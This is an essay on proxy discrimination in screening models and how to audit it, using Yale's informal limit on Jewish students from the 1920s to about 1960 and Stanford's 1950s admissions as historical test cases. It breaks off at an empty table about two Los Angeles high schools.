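# Proxies for a protected trait: Yale's legacy and "character" criteria as a test case for auditing screening models

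## Why a screening model can discriminate on a trait it never sees

Proxy discrimination occurs when a bank, employer or college doesn't use an applicant's race, sex or religion directly, but relies on some other fact, such as a postcode or a school, that leads to much the same selection. Redlining is the textbook case. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) recounts how, in the middle of the twentieth century, laws barred American banks and insurers from considering race, and many responded by refusing to serve districts where most residents were Black. Those firms discriminated deliberately, but a statistical model trained on past records can produce a similar result without anyone intending it, even without data on applicants' race or religion.

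A protected trait is a characteristic, such as religion, race or sex, that law or policy forbids using to select people. A criterion is facially neutral if it does not mention a protected trait. A screening model is a statistical or machine-learned system that scores or ranks applicants for admission, work, credit or benefits. As a working definition, a proxy is a facially neutral input, or combination of inputs, through which a decision depends on a protected trait, though scholars disagree about what other conditions a proxy should meet.

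Yale College's admissions from the 1920s to about 1960 are a well-documented human case of this kind of discrimination. The application forms had no question about religion, yet the Jewish share of each class stayed near a tenth. Dan Oren's history of Jews at Yale, cited in Washington Free Beacon's *As Yale's Jewish Population Declines to 1940s Quota Levels*, describes an informal quota that lasted into the late 1950s. Historians have read the college's internal papers, so they know what an audit should have found. We can therefore test each audit method that follows by asking whether it would have exposed the selection at Yale and what data it would have needed.

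The usual precaution, called unawareness, is to leave the protected trait out of a model's inputs in the hope of making it fair. *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (2026) repeats the standard definition, that an algorithm is fair as long as it does not explicitly use protected attributes in its decisions. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (2026) puts the same idea as a comparison: two applicants who differ only in their protected features should get the same outcome. A model without those features as inputs passes automatically, whatever it does with the rest of the file. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this deliberate omission from cases where group data are missing or unavailable. In practice, the omission often leads to missing data, since a college that never asks about religion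 has no record of it with which to check its results.

### Three routes from a hidden trait to a decision

Sometimes the other inputs reveal the trait, a route that can be called identification. An admissions officer who knows the names and birthplaces of an applicant's parents seldom needs to ask about religion. Colleges looked for such clues in the 1920s. From 1922, Harvard asked applicants about any change in their own or their father's name, according to Tablet's *Painful Admissions*, and Yale considered requiring photographs of applicants' fathers, according to Now I Know's *For God, For Country, and For Yale*. Both articles draw on *The Chosen*, the sociologist Jerome Karabel's history of admissions at Harvard, Yale and Princeton.

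A learned model can discriminate on a trait it never sees because other inputs correlate with that trait. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a bank that trains a model on twenty years of loans, with no information about skin colour, and the model learns to predict default from postcode. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, the postcode carries much of the information that the bank left out. Researchers call this a redundant encoding. Even a single value can reveal the trait. In a widely used set of US census records, Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, found that the entry "husband" under "relationship" reveals a person's sex.

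A proxy may also exist only in a combination of features. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) gives an example from German credit records in which no woman who was single had applied for a car loan, so loan purpose and marital status together can imply that an applicant is a man. The explanation for a fictional applicant's good rating lists his age, savings, loan duration, loan purpose and marital status. That explanation fits only men, even though it doesn't mention gender.

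Removing the obvious proxies for a trait may do little to prevent discrimination. Prince and Schwarcz argue that a model without access to genetic test results, for instance, will derive the missing predictive information from television habits, spending or location data. Their argument applies only if the trait helps predict the outcome in a way that no permitted input captures more directly.

An input can also create a gap between groups while revealing little about which group an applicant belongs to. This happens when the input earns points and one group rarely has it. Yale's preference for the sons of alumni is an example. In the 1950s, according to Yale Alumni Magazine, the college accepted virtually all sons of alumni, and few Jewish applicants had a father who had gone to Yale.

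A hypothetical college has 1,000 applicants, 800 from the majority and 200 from a minority. Of these, 160 majority applicants and 4 minority applicants have an alumni father. The college admits every applicant with an alumni father and a quarter of the rest, without regard to group. It therefore admits 320 majority applicants, or 40 per cent, and 53 minority applicants, or 26.5 per cent. Yet nobody could use the lack of an alumni father to pick out minority applicants, who make up 23 per cent of the 836 applicants without one, compared with 20 per cent of the whole pool.

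Credit scores can have the same effect in lending. They differ clearly between demographic groups, as Sharma notes, so a lender that favors high scores will tend to approve the groups at different rates, whether or not its model can predict anyone's race.

The remaining possibility is a bias in the training target, the quantity a model learns to predict. If people judged that quantity with the trait in mind, an accurate model will repeat their judgement. Yale's officers scored character. Daughter Number Three's *Keeping Jews Out of Yale* (2014) quotes passages from Karabel in which they discussed a "Hebraic problem" and wanted "qualities of personality and character" to count, which is reason enough to doubt that their character scores were independent of religion. A model trained on a company's past hiring decisions has the same problem if the recruiters marked women down. *Falsifying Discriminant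 Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) adds that the ideal target is usually unobservable, so developers settle for a reasonable substitute. A model can predict that substitute well and also be a good predictor of something impermissible, such as race or sex.

Biased training labels do the most damage when the protected trait is easy to infer from a model's inputs. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) switched a chosen fraction of a disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, trained ordinary models on the result, and tested them on unaltered data. In census records, where the task was to predict a high income, the model correctly identified a larger share of high earners among men than among women. Sex was not among the model's inputs, but the gap grew from 8 percentage points with clean labels to 21 when the researchers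 switched a fifth of the women's favourable labels, and to 52 when they switched four-fifths.

The other inputs in those records predict sex very well, scoring 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the Compas records of criminal defendants, the other inputs predict race only weakly (0.69), and even switching every favourable label of the Black defendants did not significantly change the gap. A model that cannot tell the groups apart spreads the harm of the bad labels over everyone.

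Each route needs its own test. An auditor can test for identification by trying to predict the trait from the model's inputs. That test would reveal very little about the invented college, where the auditor can see the effect of favoring applicants with alumni fathers only by removing the preference and repeating the selection. Neither test shows whether the target was sound, which the auditor has to check by comparing it with another outcome, such as later grades.

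### What counts as a proxy

*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, calls the definition of a racial proxy "far from obvious". Part of the difficulty is that "proxy" can refer either to a correlation, such as the one between zip code and race in lending, or to a model's reliance on that correlation, as when a credit-scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) calls the correlation proxy capacity and the reliance on it proxy use. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model can have the capacity without the use. Software could probably infer skin colour from most photographs of faces, but that does not mean every face recognition system uses that inference to someone's disadvantage.

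Some writers count any input that correlates with the trait as a proxy. This definition is easy to check, but it covers nearly every input, because most correlate at least weakly with race or sex. Whether an input counts also depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a correlation that is absent across Georgia but strong in Atlanta. In some cases, calling an input a proxy seems wrong however strong the correlation is. A test for the sickle-cell allele correlates with race, but a doctor who uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia is hardly using it as a stand-in for race.

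Removing every trace of the trait isn't always a good idea either. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) showed that doing so is incompatible with most popular fairness criteria whenever the trait and the outcome are statistically related.

Prince and Schwarcz apply a stricter test, under which a neutral practice is proxy discrimination only if it is useful at least partly because it falls harder on the protected group. They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to testing for BRCA variants, which are highly predictive of certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because it suggests a family history of those cancers. It would probably stop predicting claims if the model controlled for genetic risk, but would predict them as well as before if the model controlled for race. On this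 view, membership is therefore a proxy for genetics and not for race, even if Black customers bear most of the cost.

Weerts and colleagues apply Prince and Schwarcz's definition of proxy discrimination to religion. If education enlarges people's vocabulary and also weakens religious belief, a hiring model that rewards vocabulary in application letters will disadvantage believers. This would not be proxy discrimination under the definition, because education accounts for the link between vocabulary and belief.

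The US Federal Reserve similarly defines a proxy as an input whose predictive power comes only from its association with the group. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, objects that the same input can then be a proxy in one model but not in another that predicts a different target. His own definition leaves out the target. For each value or range of an input *X*, he calculates the share of people with that value or in that range who belong to the group, P(*Z* = 1 | *X*), and he counts the input as a proxy if the highest share reaches a threshold. A single value that reaches the threshold is enough, even if it is rare, because a flexible model can act on that specific value.

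The formula works well for criteria that identify members of a group, but poorly for criteria that reward groups unevenly. At the invented college, for example, lacking an alumni father multiplies the odds that an applicant belongs to the minority by only about 1.2. The formula also doesn't remove the need for judgement. Sharma accepts that credit scores contain evidence of group membership and that reviewers have agreed to allow them anyway.

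Another meaning of proxy discrimination depends on the selector's purpose. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman, whom Tschantz quotes, describes it as selecting one group "in order to reach another group"; in her example, a firm recruits from the top tenth of a law school class to reach effective lawyers. Purpose and effect can differ, because a selector may try to exclude a group and fail, or exclude it by accident.

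Whether Yale's preference for alumni sons counts as a proxy depends on the definition. An alumni father would have helped a Jewish applicant too, so the preference would still predict admission with religion held constant, and by that statistical check it is not a proxy. But Prince and Schwarcz also count a practice that a selector finds useful because it keeps a group out, and National Geographic presents the universities' admissions changes as a response to rising Jewish enrolment. The academic case for the preference was weak. When The Harvard Crimson's *Pedigreed Bunk* mocked it in 1925, Yale's president was reporting that alumni sons' average grades were higher by two-tenths of one per cent. Yale may still have favoured alumni sons out of loyalty or for money.

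Tschantz concludes that no set of these conditions is clearly necessary and sufficient. He doubts that anyone can eliminate proxy discrimination as such, because a precise rule against it would either be artificially narrow or forbid almost all classification. An auditor does better to state which relationship is at issue and how strong it is.

### Treatment and impact

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is selecting people because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, which is using a neutral rule that burdens a group without adequate justification. Prince and Schwarcz explain that using a proxy deliberately counts as disparate treatment, even though the trait appears nowhere in the file. An accidental proxy usually raises only a question of disparate impact, and not every field of law recognises such claims. In fields that do, the organisation can defend its rule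 as a business necessity.

*Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) calls deliberate proxy discrimination "masking" and describes the accidental kind as probably more common. European law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination, but Weerts and colleagues note that direct discrimination there doesn't require intent.

In these terms, a college that favours the sons of alumni to limit its number of Jewish students engages in disparate treatment. Another college might adopt the same rule out of gratitude to its donors and face, at most, a claim of disparate impact. Given the same applicants, both would admit the same class, so an auditor could not tell from admission figures alone which college intended to limit Jewish enrolment.

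## How Yale chose its students, 1921 to 1961

In the first two decades of the twentieth century, a boy got into Yale mainly by sitting examinations. Karabel, quoted in History News Network's *New book shows how elite colleges eschewed standards to keep out Jews*, writes that Harvard, Yale and Princeton admitted those who passed, "regardless of social background". The system still favoured the rich, because the exams covered Latin and Greek and most public schools taught neither. Christopher Avery, who teaches public policy at Harvard, reviewed Karabel's book in Harvard Magazine's *Assessing Admissions* and highlighted its finding that before 1920 more than half of the students entered "with qualifications", meaning that they had not passed every exam. The colleges were therefore already using discretion to admit boys who fell short of the academic standard, and Avery argues that in the 1920s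 they began using it to reject boys who met that standard.

More Jewish boys were applying by then. According to Yale Daily News, the student newspaper, parents of public school pupils complained about the Latin requirement, and admission became fairer in the early 1920s. Conservative alumni feared that Yale would become like Columbia, where about half of the students were Jewish. *Social closure in American elite higher education* (Swartz, 2008), a review essay on Karabel's book, mentions an earlier meeting, in 1918, at which New England deans discussed how to limit the number of Jewish students.

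### The count of 1922

In the autumn of 1922 Frederick Jones, the dean of Yale College, and the college's registrar listed the Jewish students in each of sixteen classes. The historian Marcia Synnott found their figures in the dean's papers. *The Half-Opened Door* (Synnott, 1982) reports that the Jewish share rose from 6.7 per cent in the class of 1911 to 10.8 per cent in the class of 1926, the freshmen who had just arrived. These figures are unusually valuable because Synnott could find no annual admissions statistics.

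The Washington Free Beacon, drawing on Oren's history, gives a higher figure of 13 per cent for the freshmen of 1921, who would become the class of 1925. Both figures may be right, since the share could have peaked in 1921 and fallen a year later. Jones was also dean of only one of Yale's three undergraduate schools, so his count covered fewer people than a count of all Yale freshmen would have. Yale's admission forms did not ask for religion, so whoever drew up a list of freshmen had to rely on other records or on judgement, and two people could easily disagree.

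On either figure, Yale had far fewer Jewish students than Harvard, where they made up 21.5 per cent of freshmen in 1922, by Synnott's account. Yale's officials were still alarmed. The notes to an earlier article, *The Admission and Assimilation of Minority Students at Harvard, Yale, and Princeton* (Synnott, 1979), list a memorandum of 12 May 1922 on the "Problems Arising" from growing Jewish enrolment. Robert Corwin, who chaired the board of admissions, corresponded with Jones that month and with the dean of Williams College that autumn. President James Angell had Corwin ask the undergraduate deans how many Jewish students had faced disciplinary action.

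Corwin thought Yale already had enough Jewish students, "about all of this race that it can well handle", and complained that they graduated "as alien in morals and manners as they were upon admission" (Blakemore, 2023, *Why do colleges have legacy admissions?*). He conceded that they did as well academically as their classmates, and Oren found that their grades in the 1920s were higher on average. A stricter examination would therefore not have reduced their number, and might have increased it. Corwin instead recommended "non-intellectual requirements": letters of recommendation, in-person interviews and psychological tests.

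None of these requirements mentions religion, and a college might want any of them for ordinary reasons. But the Yale official who proposed them wrote down what they were for, and that record ties them to religion.

### The limit of 850 and the preference for alumni sons

In 1923 Yale capped the freshman class at 850. Angell explained the decision to more than 500 alumni in New Haven, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *Explain Policies of Yale and Princeton*. He said the university would not take more students than it could house and teach properly. It would consider candidates primarily on scholarship, and would take character and personality into account "as usual". In the newspaper's account, he said nothing about Jewish students.

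Before Yale limited enrollment, admitting one qualified boy did not take a place from another. Once qualified applicants outnumbered places, being qualified was no longer enough. The admissions board had to rank applicants, and any quality it chose to reward could decide who got in. Synnott says Yale adopted the limit hoping to make it easier to pick the "most desirable" applicants. Oren told the Yale Daily News that it was "clearly a veiled attempt to limit the number of Jews at Yale". Yale could publicly cite the housing shortage that followed the First World War as its reason.

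By 1925 Yale had announced another rule, under which it would admit sons and grandsons of alumni ahead of applicants with higher marks in the entrance examinations. The Harvard Crimson reported the rule and added that the admissions committee was considering choosing freshmen largely by personal interview. The rule was a legacy preference, an advantage in admission for the children of alumni, extended here to grandsons. A Crimson editorial pointed out that if the sons of Yale men really were the better scholars, as Angell maintained, they would get in on a test of scholarship without any help.

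Synnott found that Yale tried to hold the Jewish share at about 10 to 12 per cent, starting with the class of 1928, which entered in 1924. That was close to the level Jones had just counted, so the policy stopped a rise rather than forcing a steep fall. Princeton, by contrast, halved its number of Jewish students in 1924, to about 3 per cent of the student body. Harvard cut its share from almost 27 per cent to between 10 and 15 per cent, beginning with the class of 1930.

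The Yale officials who ran the policy did not acknowledge it. When critics accused American universities of discriminating against Jews, Yale officials replied that a man of any race or creed with the proper credentials was eligible, according to *Discrimination Against Jews in American Universities Charged and Denied*, an article from the Jewish news service JTA. Strictly speaking, this was true because Yale never barred Jews as such, but being eligible was no longer enough to get in.

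### What the application form asked

From the autumn of 1922, Harvard's application form asked for "Race and Color", "Religious Preference", the mother's maiden name and the father's birthplace, as well as any change of name. If an applicant left his religion blank, his school principal had to tick a box for Protestant, Roman Catholic, Hebrew or unknown. Princeton asked about religious preference until 1950. Most northern colleges dropped their question at about that time, after four reports between 1947 and 1949 had attacked discrimination in higher education. Popular accounts often merge the histories of Harvard, Yale and Princeton, saying that all three added questions about race and religion in the 1920s and removed them after the Second World War.

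Yale's application forms did not ask about race or religion, but they did ask for the father's full name and birthplace and the mother's maiden name. In 1934 Yale added the mother's birthplace. Synnott writes in her main text that all three universities asked about race and religion, but her note on the Yale forms, based on letters to Angell from 1930 and 1934, is more exact.

Harvard officials could read an applicant's religion on the application, while Yale officials had to infer it from family details or an interview. This difference matters to anyone who hopes to prevent discrimination by removing a field from a form. Oren told a podcast that Yale's interviewers "started asking questions about parental ethnic background". He said that at least once a year the dean of the college and the dean of admissions went through the list of admitted students, guessed who was Jewish, and congratulated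 themselves when the total was near 10 per cent.

### Keeping the share steady

Corwin tracked the number of Jewish students for at least a decade, and in January 1933 he sent Angell a table "showing our Jewish population for the last ten years". Kabaservice (1999), in *The Birth of a New Institution*, a history of Yale's admissions adapted from a biography of one of its presidents, says that before the war the college accepted nine applicants in ten. At that rate, a class of 850 implies roughly a hundred rejections a year, about the number of Jewish students in the whole class. Officials could therefore hold the Jewish share where they wanted it with a few dozen decisions, and nobody would have noticed from the overall admission rate.

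The war disturbed this arrangement. Young men were leaving for the forces, but Jewish boys tended to finish school earlier, so more of them could start college before they could be drafted. Edward Noyes, by then chairman of the board of admissions, wrote in his report for 1943–44 that he had decided to apply standards "more severe than in the past" to "this group", so that its members would not reach "an undue proportion" in Yale's dormitories. The Washington Free Beacon quotes the passage from Karabel's book.

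Noyes's report is the clearest evidence that Yale limited Jewish admissions and was not just applying criteria that happened to disadvantage Jewish applicants. Under a fixed criterion, such as a preference for alumni sons, the Jewish share would have risen when more Jewish boys applied and fewer others did. Noyes expected this and raised the standard for Jewish applicants.

In 1946 Yale passed a resolution against quotas based on race or religion. Oren found that the informal limit outlasted it, and the surviving figures support him. Daniel Rose, who graduated in 1951, once asked the admissions office for a list of Jewish students to raise money for a Jewish charity. He remembered a class of 1,100 and a list of exactly 110 names. He may have rounded the numbers, but the existence of the list means that the office was keeping track of a trait it did not ask about. Kabaservice puts the Jewish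 share at around 10 per cent throughout the 1950s. Oren told JTA that it never went much above that between the 1920s and the 1950s.

Some of the rules that put pressure on Jewish applicants in those years applied to everybody. Kabaservice gives the example of a boy from the Bronx High School of Science, a mostly Jewish public school in New York that admitted pupils by examination. President Whitney Griswold had a low opinion of public schools and discounted test scores, which were the boy's best evidence. Such a boy had probably specialised in science, his family was seldom rich, and he had no father or older schoolmates at Yale. Admissions officers also considered applicants' "physical characteristics", which Kabaservice sees as part of a preference for the average, all-round boy over the cleverer one who did not fit the Yale type. During Griswold's first five years, from 1950, Bronx Science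 sent seven graduates to Yale, while Phillips Andover, a private boarding school with much less demanding academic selection, sent 275.

Those two numbers are not enough to determine how much the limit contributed. Each obstacle Kabaservice lists would also have hurt a Protestant boy at Bronx Science, and his account omits the number of applicants from each school, which would help.

Arthur Howe, who became the first full-time director of admissions in 1954, loosened some of these rules. He drew students from more schools, over 500 by 1960 compared with 300 in 1940, and almost all of the additional schools were public. He kept the legacy preference and defended it in a 1955 interview, reported in Cooper's *Yale Admissions Head Defends Policy Against Alumni Attacks In Two Areas*. He described the policy as "give the boy a break": Yale would take an alumni son who could clearly do the work,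 provided that "his personality does not bar him". He thought that 30 to 40 of the 230 alumni sons who had entered that autumn might not have got in otherwise, and said this was the smallest such group ever. He justified the preference by citing the alumni's loyalty and their "moral and financial support".

### The process in 1960

By 1960 Yale had 4,760 applications for about a thousand places. Katharine Kinkead, a reporter for *The New Yorker*, spent part of that spring in the admissions office, where Howe let her read applicants' folders if she promised to disguise the boys' identities. *The Brightest Ever* (Kinkead, 1960) describes a procedure with most of the parts of a modern screening model: a standard set of inputs, a statistical forecast, a pair of numerical scores and a final grade. People did the work that software would do now, except for the forecast, which was already calculated.

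The application was ten pages long. The applicant described his family and schooling and attached a photograph. His principal gave him two scores, from 1 (outstanding) to 9 (not recommended), for "promise as a student" and "promise as a person". A teacher commented on his curiosity, industry, integrity, concern for others and influence on others, and was invited to mention any weaknesses. Admissions staff interviewed applicants in New Haven and on tours of schools, and 1,100 alumni around the country interviewed about 3,000 applicants a year.

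Paul Burnham, who ran Yale's Office of Educational Research, predicted each applicant's average grade as a freshman. He and his staff first averaged the applicant's school marks on a scale with a pass mark of 60, leaving out courses they considered worthless. They then adjusted the average for how severely the school graded. Burnham knew this for several hundred schools because Yale had been comparing its freshmen's grades with their earlier marks since 1927. The adjustment could lower a 95 to 79. Only two schools in the country graded more severely than Yale, and he gave their pupils an extra point. He combined the adjusted average with the applicant's scores on the College Board tests, the national entrance examinations, to make the prediction.

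The forecasts were fairly accurate. Burnham told Kinkead that they fell within four points of a student's actual average for half of the class and within six points for two-thirds of it. If the errors followed a bell curve, their standard deviation was about six points. The freshman average that year was 76.5, so a boy with a forecast of 87 was very likely to do better than the typical student.

The other score was a personal rating for character, personality or promise as a person, as distinct from academic record. Each reader of a folder judged the boy without a formula, using his interviews and what other people had written about him, and readers could differ widely. In the sample entry that Howe explained to the admissions committee, a principal gave the applicant a 2 for personal promise, and three Yale readers gave him a 3, a 5 and a 4.

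At least two people normally read each folder, and each also gave an overall grade of A, B or C. If they disagreed, Howe or his colleague Waldo Johnston, who handled alumni relations, decided the grade. Kinkead reports no fixed rule for combining the academic and personal scores into a letter grade. Howe told her that the office wanted "brains and character" and put neither first, and Burnham said that his forecasts were not usually decisive.

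Each autumn Yale sorted the applicants from fifty or sixty private and public schools into groups and practically promised admission to those in the top group. By the time the committee met in April, Yale had made 515 of these commitments, about a third of its eventual offers. Harvard and Princeton ran similar schemes. Kabaservice thinks these schemes gave further advantages to boys who already had many.

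The nine-member committee sat for about two weeks. Kinkead, who heard Howe open the first meeting but had to leave before the voting began, reported 1,631 applicants with an A, 249 with a B and 2,514 with a C. The committee admitted 1,509, fewer than the number of As. The readers had already marked the C applicants, 57 per cent of those graded, for rejection. The committee reopened some of those cases and reviewed the As again, but the readers had done most of the selection on their work cards, so an auditor who examined only the committee's votes would miss most of the selection.

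Each applicant took up four or five lines in the volumes on the committee's table. The first line gave his name and, for an alumni son, his father's class at Yale. The lines below it gave his home town, school, personal ratings, adjusted average and test scores, along with Burnham's forecast, and no line gave his religion.

Yale announced in its admissions booklet that alumni sons had an advantage. Johnston told Kinkead that Yale had admitted about three-quarters of the 428 alumni sons who applied the previous year, while in 1960 it admitted about a third of all applicants. The committee also spent at least half a day at the end of its meetings reviewing the alumni sons it had turned down, because, Johnston said, one such rejection could do more harm in an area than admitting ten similar boys could repair.

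### The boy with the forecast of 87

Kinkead followed several applicants through the process, and the case of one she calls Ned Summers shows that a poor personal rating could outweigh strong grades and test scores. He came from a large and excellent high school in the Midwest, where his average was 92. He scored 796 out of 800 on the verbal aptitude test and 750 on the mathematical one, and Burnham predicted a freshman average of 87. His school gave him the top mark as a student and a 4 as a person. One teacher called him awkward and inarticulate, but also friendly and "intent on doing a good job". The Yale interviewer found him "inarticulate, uninteresting, dull, run-of-the-mill" and wrote that he would prefer to see him go to Harvard. The readers' initial rating of B fell to a C, and the committee put him on the reserve list, from which he never got a place.

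Kinkead took the folder to Ernest Thompson, a former member of the committee, and asked him to explain the grade. He told her that there is sometimes no logical reason for feeling uneasy about a boy, and that an experienced reader carries "a mental picture of a boy like this" who would have been better off elsewhere. Thompson compared boys with earlier applicants he remembered. A statistical model also compares new applicants with earlier ones, but the earlier cases are kept on file, where someone else can examine them.

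Kinkead does not mention Summers's religion, so his case is not evidence that Yale turned him down for being Jewish. But it shows that Yale could reject a boy because of an interviewer's impression, even if he had one of the strongest academic forecasts in the pool. If interviewers were harder on Jewish boys, their prejudice would have affected who got in even without a quota.

The personal side could also work in an applicant's favour. Yale admitted a Puerto Rican boy with a forecast of 62, whose parents were on relief and whose headmaster believed that his best work lay ahead of him, but rejected a football player with a forecast of 61 whom every interviewer liked. Howe admitted a friend of Kinkead's family over a boy with better marks because, he said, "we just thought he was more of a guy". Thompson said that after setting aside the five hundred strongest and five hundred weakest candidates,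 Yale could throw the remaining cards down the stairs, pick up any thousand and get just as good a class.

Yale judged applicants on promise as a person, character, integrity, and influence on others, categories so broad that an admissions reader could fit almost any preference into them. Writers sometimes give "solidity" as the official name of the quality Yale wanted, but it was not one of the college's criteria. Kinkead used the word, along with "purpose" and "talent", to describe the impression that the A folders usually made on her.

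### Whether the limit was still in force

The written rules of 1960 were facially neutral, covering marks, tests, schools, alumni fathers and personal promise. Arthur Tuttle, who dealt with the private schools, told Kinkead that Yale had no quotas for individual schools "or of any other kind". According to Kabaservice, the admissions office officially avoided considering race or religion, on the grounds that doing so would be discrimination. Designers of screening models now call this approach unawareness.

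The committee's volumes had no space for an applicant's race or religion, but the staff could hardly avoid noticing them, and both came up in discussion. Every year two staff members interviewed about 150 boys at a club in New York, who sometimes included Orthodox Jews in skullcaps asking about kosher food and tests on Saturdays. In a letter to the principal of a Black applicant, Howe wrote that the boy seemed to represent "the kind of leadership that his race critically needs". The committee debated for an hour and a half whether a boy from a small fundamentalist sect could adjust to Yale, and then accepted him.

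Kinkead saw no sign of a limit on Jewish students, but she was not in the room for the votes. Oren dates the end of the limit to about 1960, and Karabel dates it to 1962, when the Jewish share of the entering class began to climb. Kinkead's report therefore comes from either the last years of the limit or just after it. The report does not show which, because Yale could have used the same procedures, and described them to her in the same way, with or without a limit.

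### Why Yale did it

Historians largely agree that Yale restricted the number of Jewish students, but they differ over the reason. Oren calls the cap on class size a pretext and stresses the wish to keep Jews out, and Corwin's memoranda support him. Synnott agrees that there was a quota but writes that the demand for it came from the faculty, especially professors who had graduated from the college. She does not consider either president of the period antisemitic, and writes that they could not change the minds of the faculty and the alumni.

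Karabel gives more weight to the institution's interests. He told Tablet that whether an official was personally antisemitic hardly seemed to matter, because the students, whom the colleges called their "paying guests", were antisemitic, and ignoring that would have had consequences. Harvard's president, Abbott Lawrence Lowell, compared the problem to that of a summer hotel that admits Jews and is ruined because the other guests leave. In a 1984 article, Karabel wrote that even unprejudiced administrators would have been under enormous pressure to do the same. Avery accepts much of this and also thinks that no elite college of the time could have selected on academic results alone, because it would have lost its wealthy applicants to its rivals.

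The war years are a hard case for the financial explanation. Yale was short of students and Jewish boys were applying, but Noyes responded by making it harder for them to get in. In the short run that cost the college money. It might still have made sense as a way to keep Protestant families loyal after the war, which is the kind of calculation Karabel has in mind. But a financial motive that can explain both admitting fee-paying students and rejecting them is hard to test.

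Another explanation is that Yale was protecting a social class, and that Jews were the largest group of outsiders applying. The sociologist Joseph Soares emphasises class. Swartz, summarising Karabel, describes "character" as a code for an entire social ethos, and Synnott writes that Harvard, Yale and Princeton discouraged Black applicants and may have had quotas for Catholics. Enrolment from boarding schools also fits this explanation. In 1930, according to Karabel's figures, nearly two-thirds of the graduates of twelve leading preparatory schools went on to one of the three universities, where they made up more than a quarter of the entering classes.

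Class alone does not explain why Yale counted its Jewish students, however. A college that simply preferred rich boys from the right schools would have had no need to compile a table of Jewish students, or to go through each year's list and guess who was Jewish. It could have let their number vary with how many came from such families.

The evidence for a simple preference for wealth is also weaker by 1960. Howe's figures for the committee show that the readers gave an A to 721 of the 1,957 boys who had applied for scholarships and to 910 of the 2,437 who had not, which is 37 per cent of each group. These equal rates do not prove that the readers treated both groups equally. Howe had said in 1955 that scholarship students generally did better at Yale, so the poorer applicants may have needed stronger records to earn the same grade. In 1960 the committee also rejected an important benefactor's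 son with a school average of 72.3.

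## Getting group labels when the application form does not ask

Howe's figures for 1960 let us compare scholarship applicants with the rest, but we can't do the same for Jewish applicants because Yale's admissions volumes did not identify them. Auditors of screening models often have this problem because the organisation has no record of who belongs to each group.

An auditor can ask people directly, match them to official records, infer their group from names and addresses, or use certain schools or districts as stand-ins for the group. Sometimes group totals are enough, and the auditor doesn't need to label individuals. All of these methods produce errors, some large enough to change an audit's conclusion.

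### Asking people

The simplest method is to ask applicants and store the answers where decision-makers can't see them. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) explains that American law requires mortgage lenders to collect and report applicants' race and ethnicity, but generally forbids lenders offering other kinds of credit from collecting them.

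Until 1950, Stanford asked about religion on the same form that its admissions staff read. *A Matter Requiring the Utmost Discretion* (2022), the report of a Stanford task force on the university's past treatment of Jewish applicants, says that many applicants left blank one or both of the questions about church membership and church preference. One applicant skipped the membership question but wrote under church preference that she belonged to a San Francisco synagogue.

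The university's chaplain also surveyed enrolled students until 1947 and never found that more than about 5 per cent were Jewish. The task force doubts these figures, since Jewish students may not have wanted to identify themselves to the staff of a church. Fear of discrimination can be a stronger reason to stay silent. Wang and colleagues mention job applicants who withhold their gender for this reason in fields dominated by the other sex. If an employer treats those applicants worse, an audit that leaves them out will understate the gap.

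A survey of students also misses everyone the college rejected, so it can show a group's share of the class but not its selection rate.

### Stanford and two Los Angeles high schools

By 1953 Stanford's stated policy was to pay no attention to applicants' race or religion. That February Fred Glover, the assistant to the university's president, wrote a memo about a conversation with Rixford Snyder, the director of admissions. Snyder was concerned that more than a quarter of the men's applications came from Jewish boys, and he told Glover that this forced him to disregard the stated policy. The year before, Glover wrote, "we had 150 Jewish applicants, of whom we accepted 50". Glover thought Snyder's approach "made sense". The historian Charles Petersen found the memo in the president's papers and wrote about it in 2021, and Stanford set up the task force a few months later.

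The task force found that 1,630 men applied in 1952 for 810 places. If the memo was right, Stanford accepted a third of its Jewish applicants and roughly half of the other 1,480 men, who were competing for about 760 places.

It isn't clear how Snyder counted Jewish applicants. The form still asked for the father's occupation, the mother's maiden name and a photograph, but the task force doubts that these were enough to identify them with certainty. Harvard had handled the same uncertainty in the 1920s by grading its guesses, from J1 for conclusive evidence that a student was Jewish down to J3 for a possibility. Snyder's figures are also hard to reconcile. His 150 Jewish applicants made up 9 per cent of the men who applied in 1952. A year later he put the share above 25 per cent, although the total number of male applications was only ten higher than on the same date the year before. Either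 Jewish applications had nearly trebled or at least one of the figures was a rough guess.

Snyder could find Jewish applicants more easily by looking at their schools. He told Glover that the student bodies of some Los Angeles high schools, such as Beverly Hills and Fairfax, were "95 to 98% Jewish". He also had wide discretion to reject applicants without mentioning religion. Stanford scored applicants out of ten, with three points for the school record, three for an aptitude test and four for personal qualities and promise.

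The task force had no usable religious labels, so it used the same two schools as a stand-in. It had no record of how many people had applied from each school either, but the registrar's annual reports listed how many students had enrolled. Each report gave only a three-year total, so the task force worked backwards to find every set of yearly numbers that fitted. If *V* is the number of students who enrolled from a school in a year and *A* is the published total, then

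*A*(*t*) = *V*(*t* − 2) + *V*(*t* − 1) + *V*(*t*)

Fairfax's total for 1953 to 1955 was 1. That student could have enrolled in any of the three years, and each possibility determines the numbers for all the other years. Beverly Hills' total for those years was 13, which allows 105 combinations. (The task force gives 125, but its table repeats some rows.) Comparing consecutive totals rules out some combinations. The Beverly Hills total fell from 29 in the 1954 report to 13 in the 1955 report, which replaced the 1952 count with the 1955 count, so the school must have sent 16 more students in 1952 than in 1955.

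| Year | Fairfax: three-year total | Fairfax: possible number that year | Beverly Hills: three-year total | Beverly Hills: possible number that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
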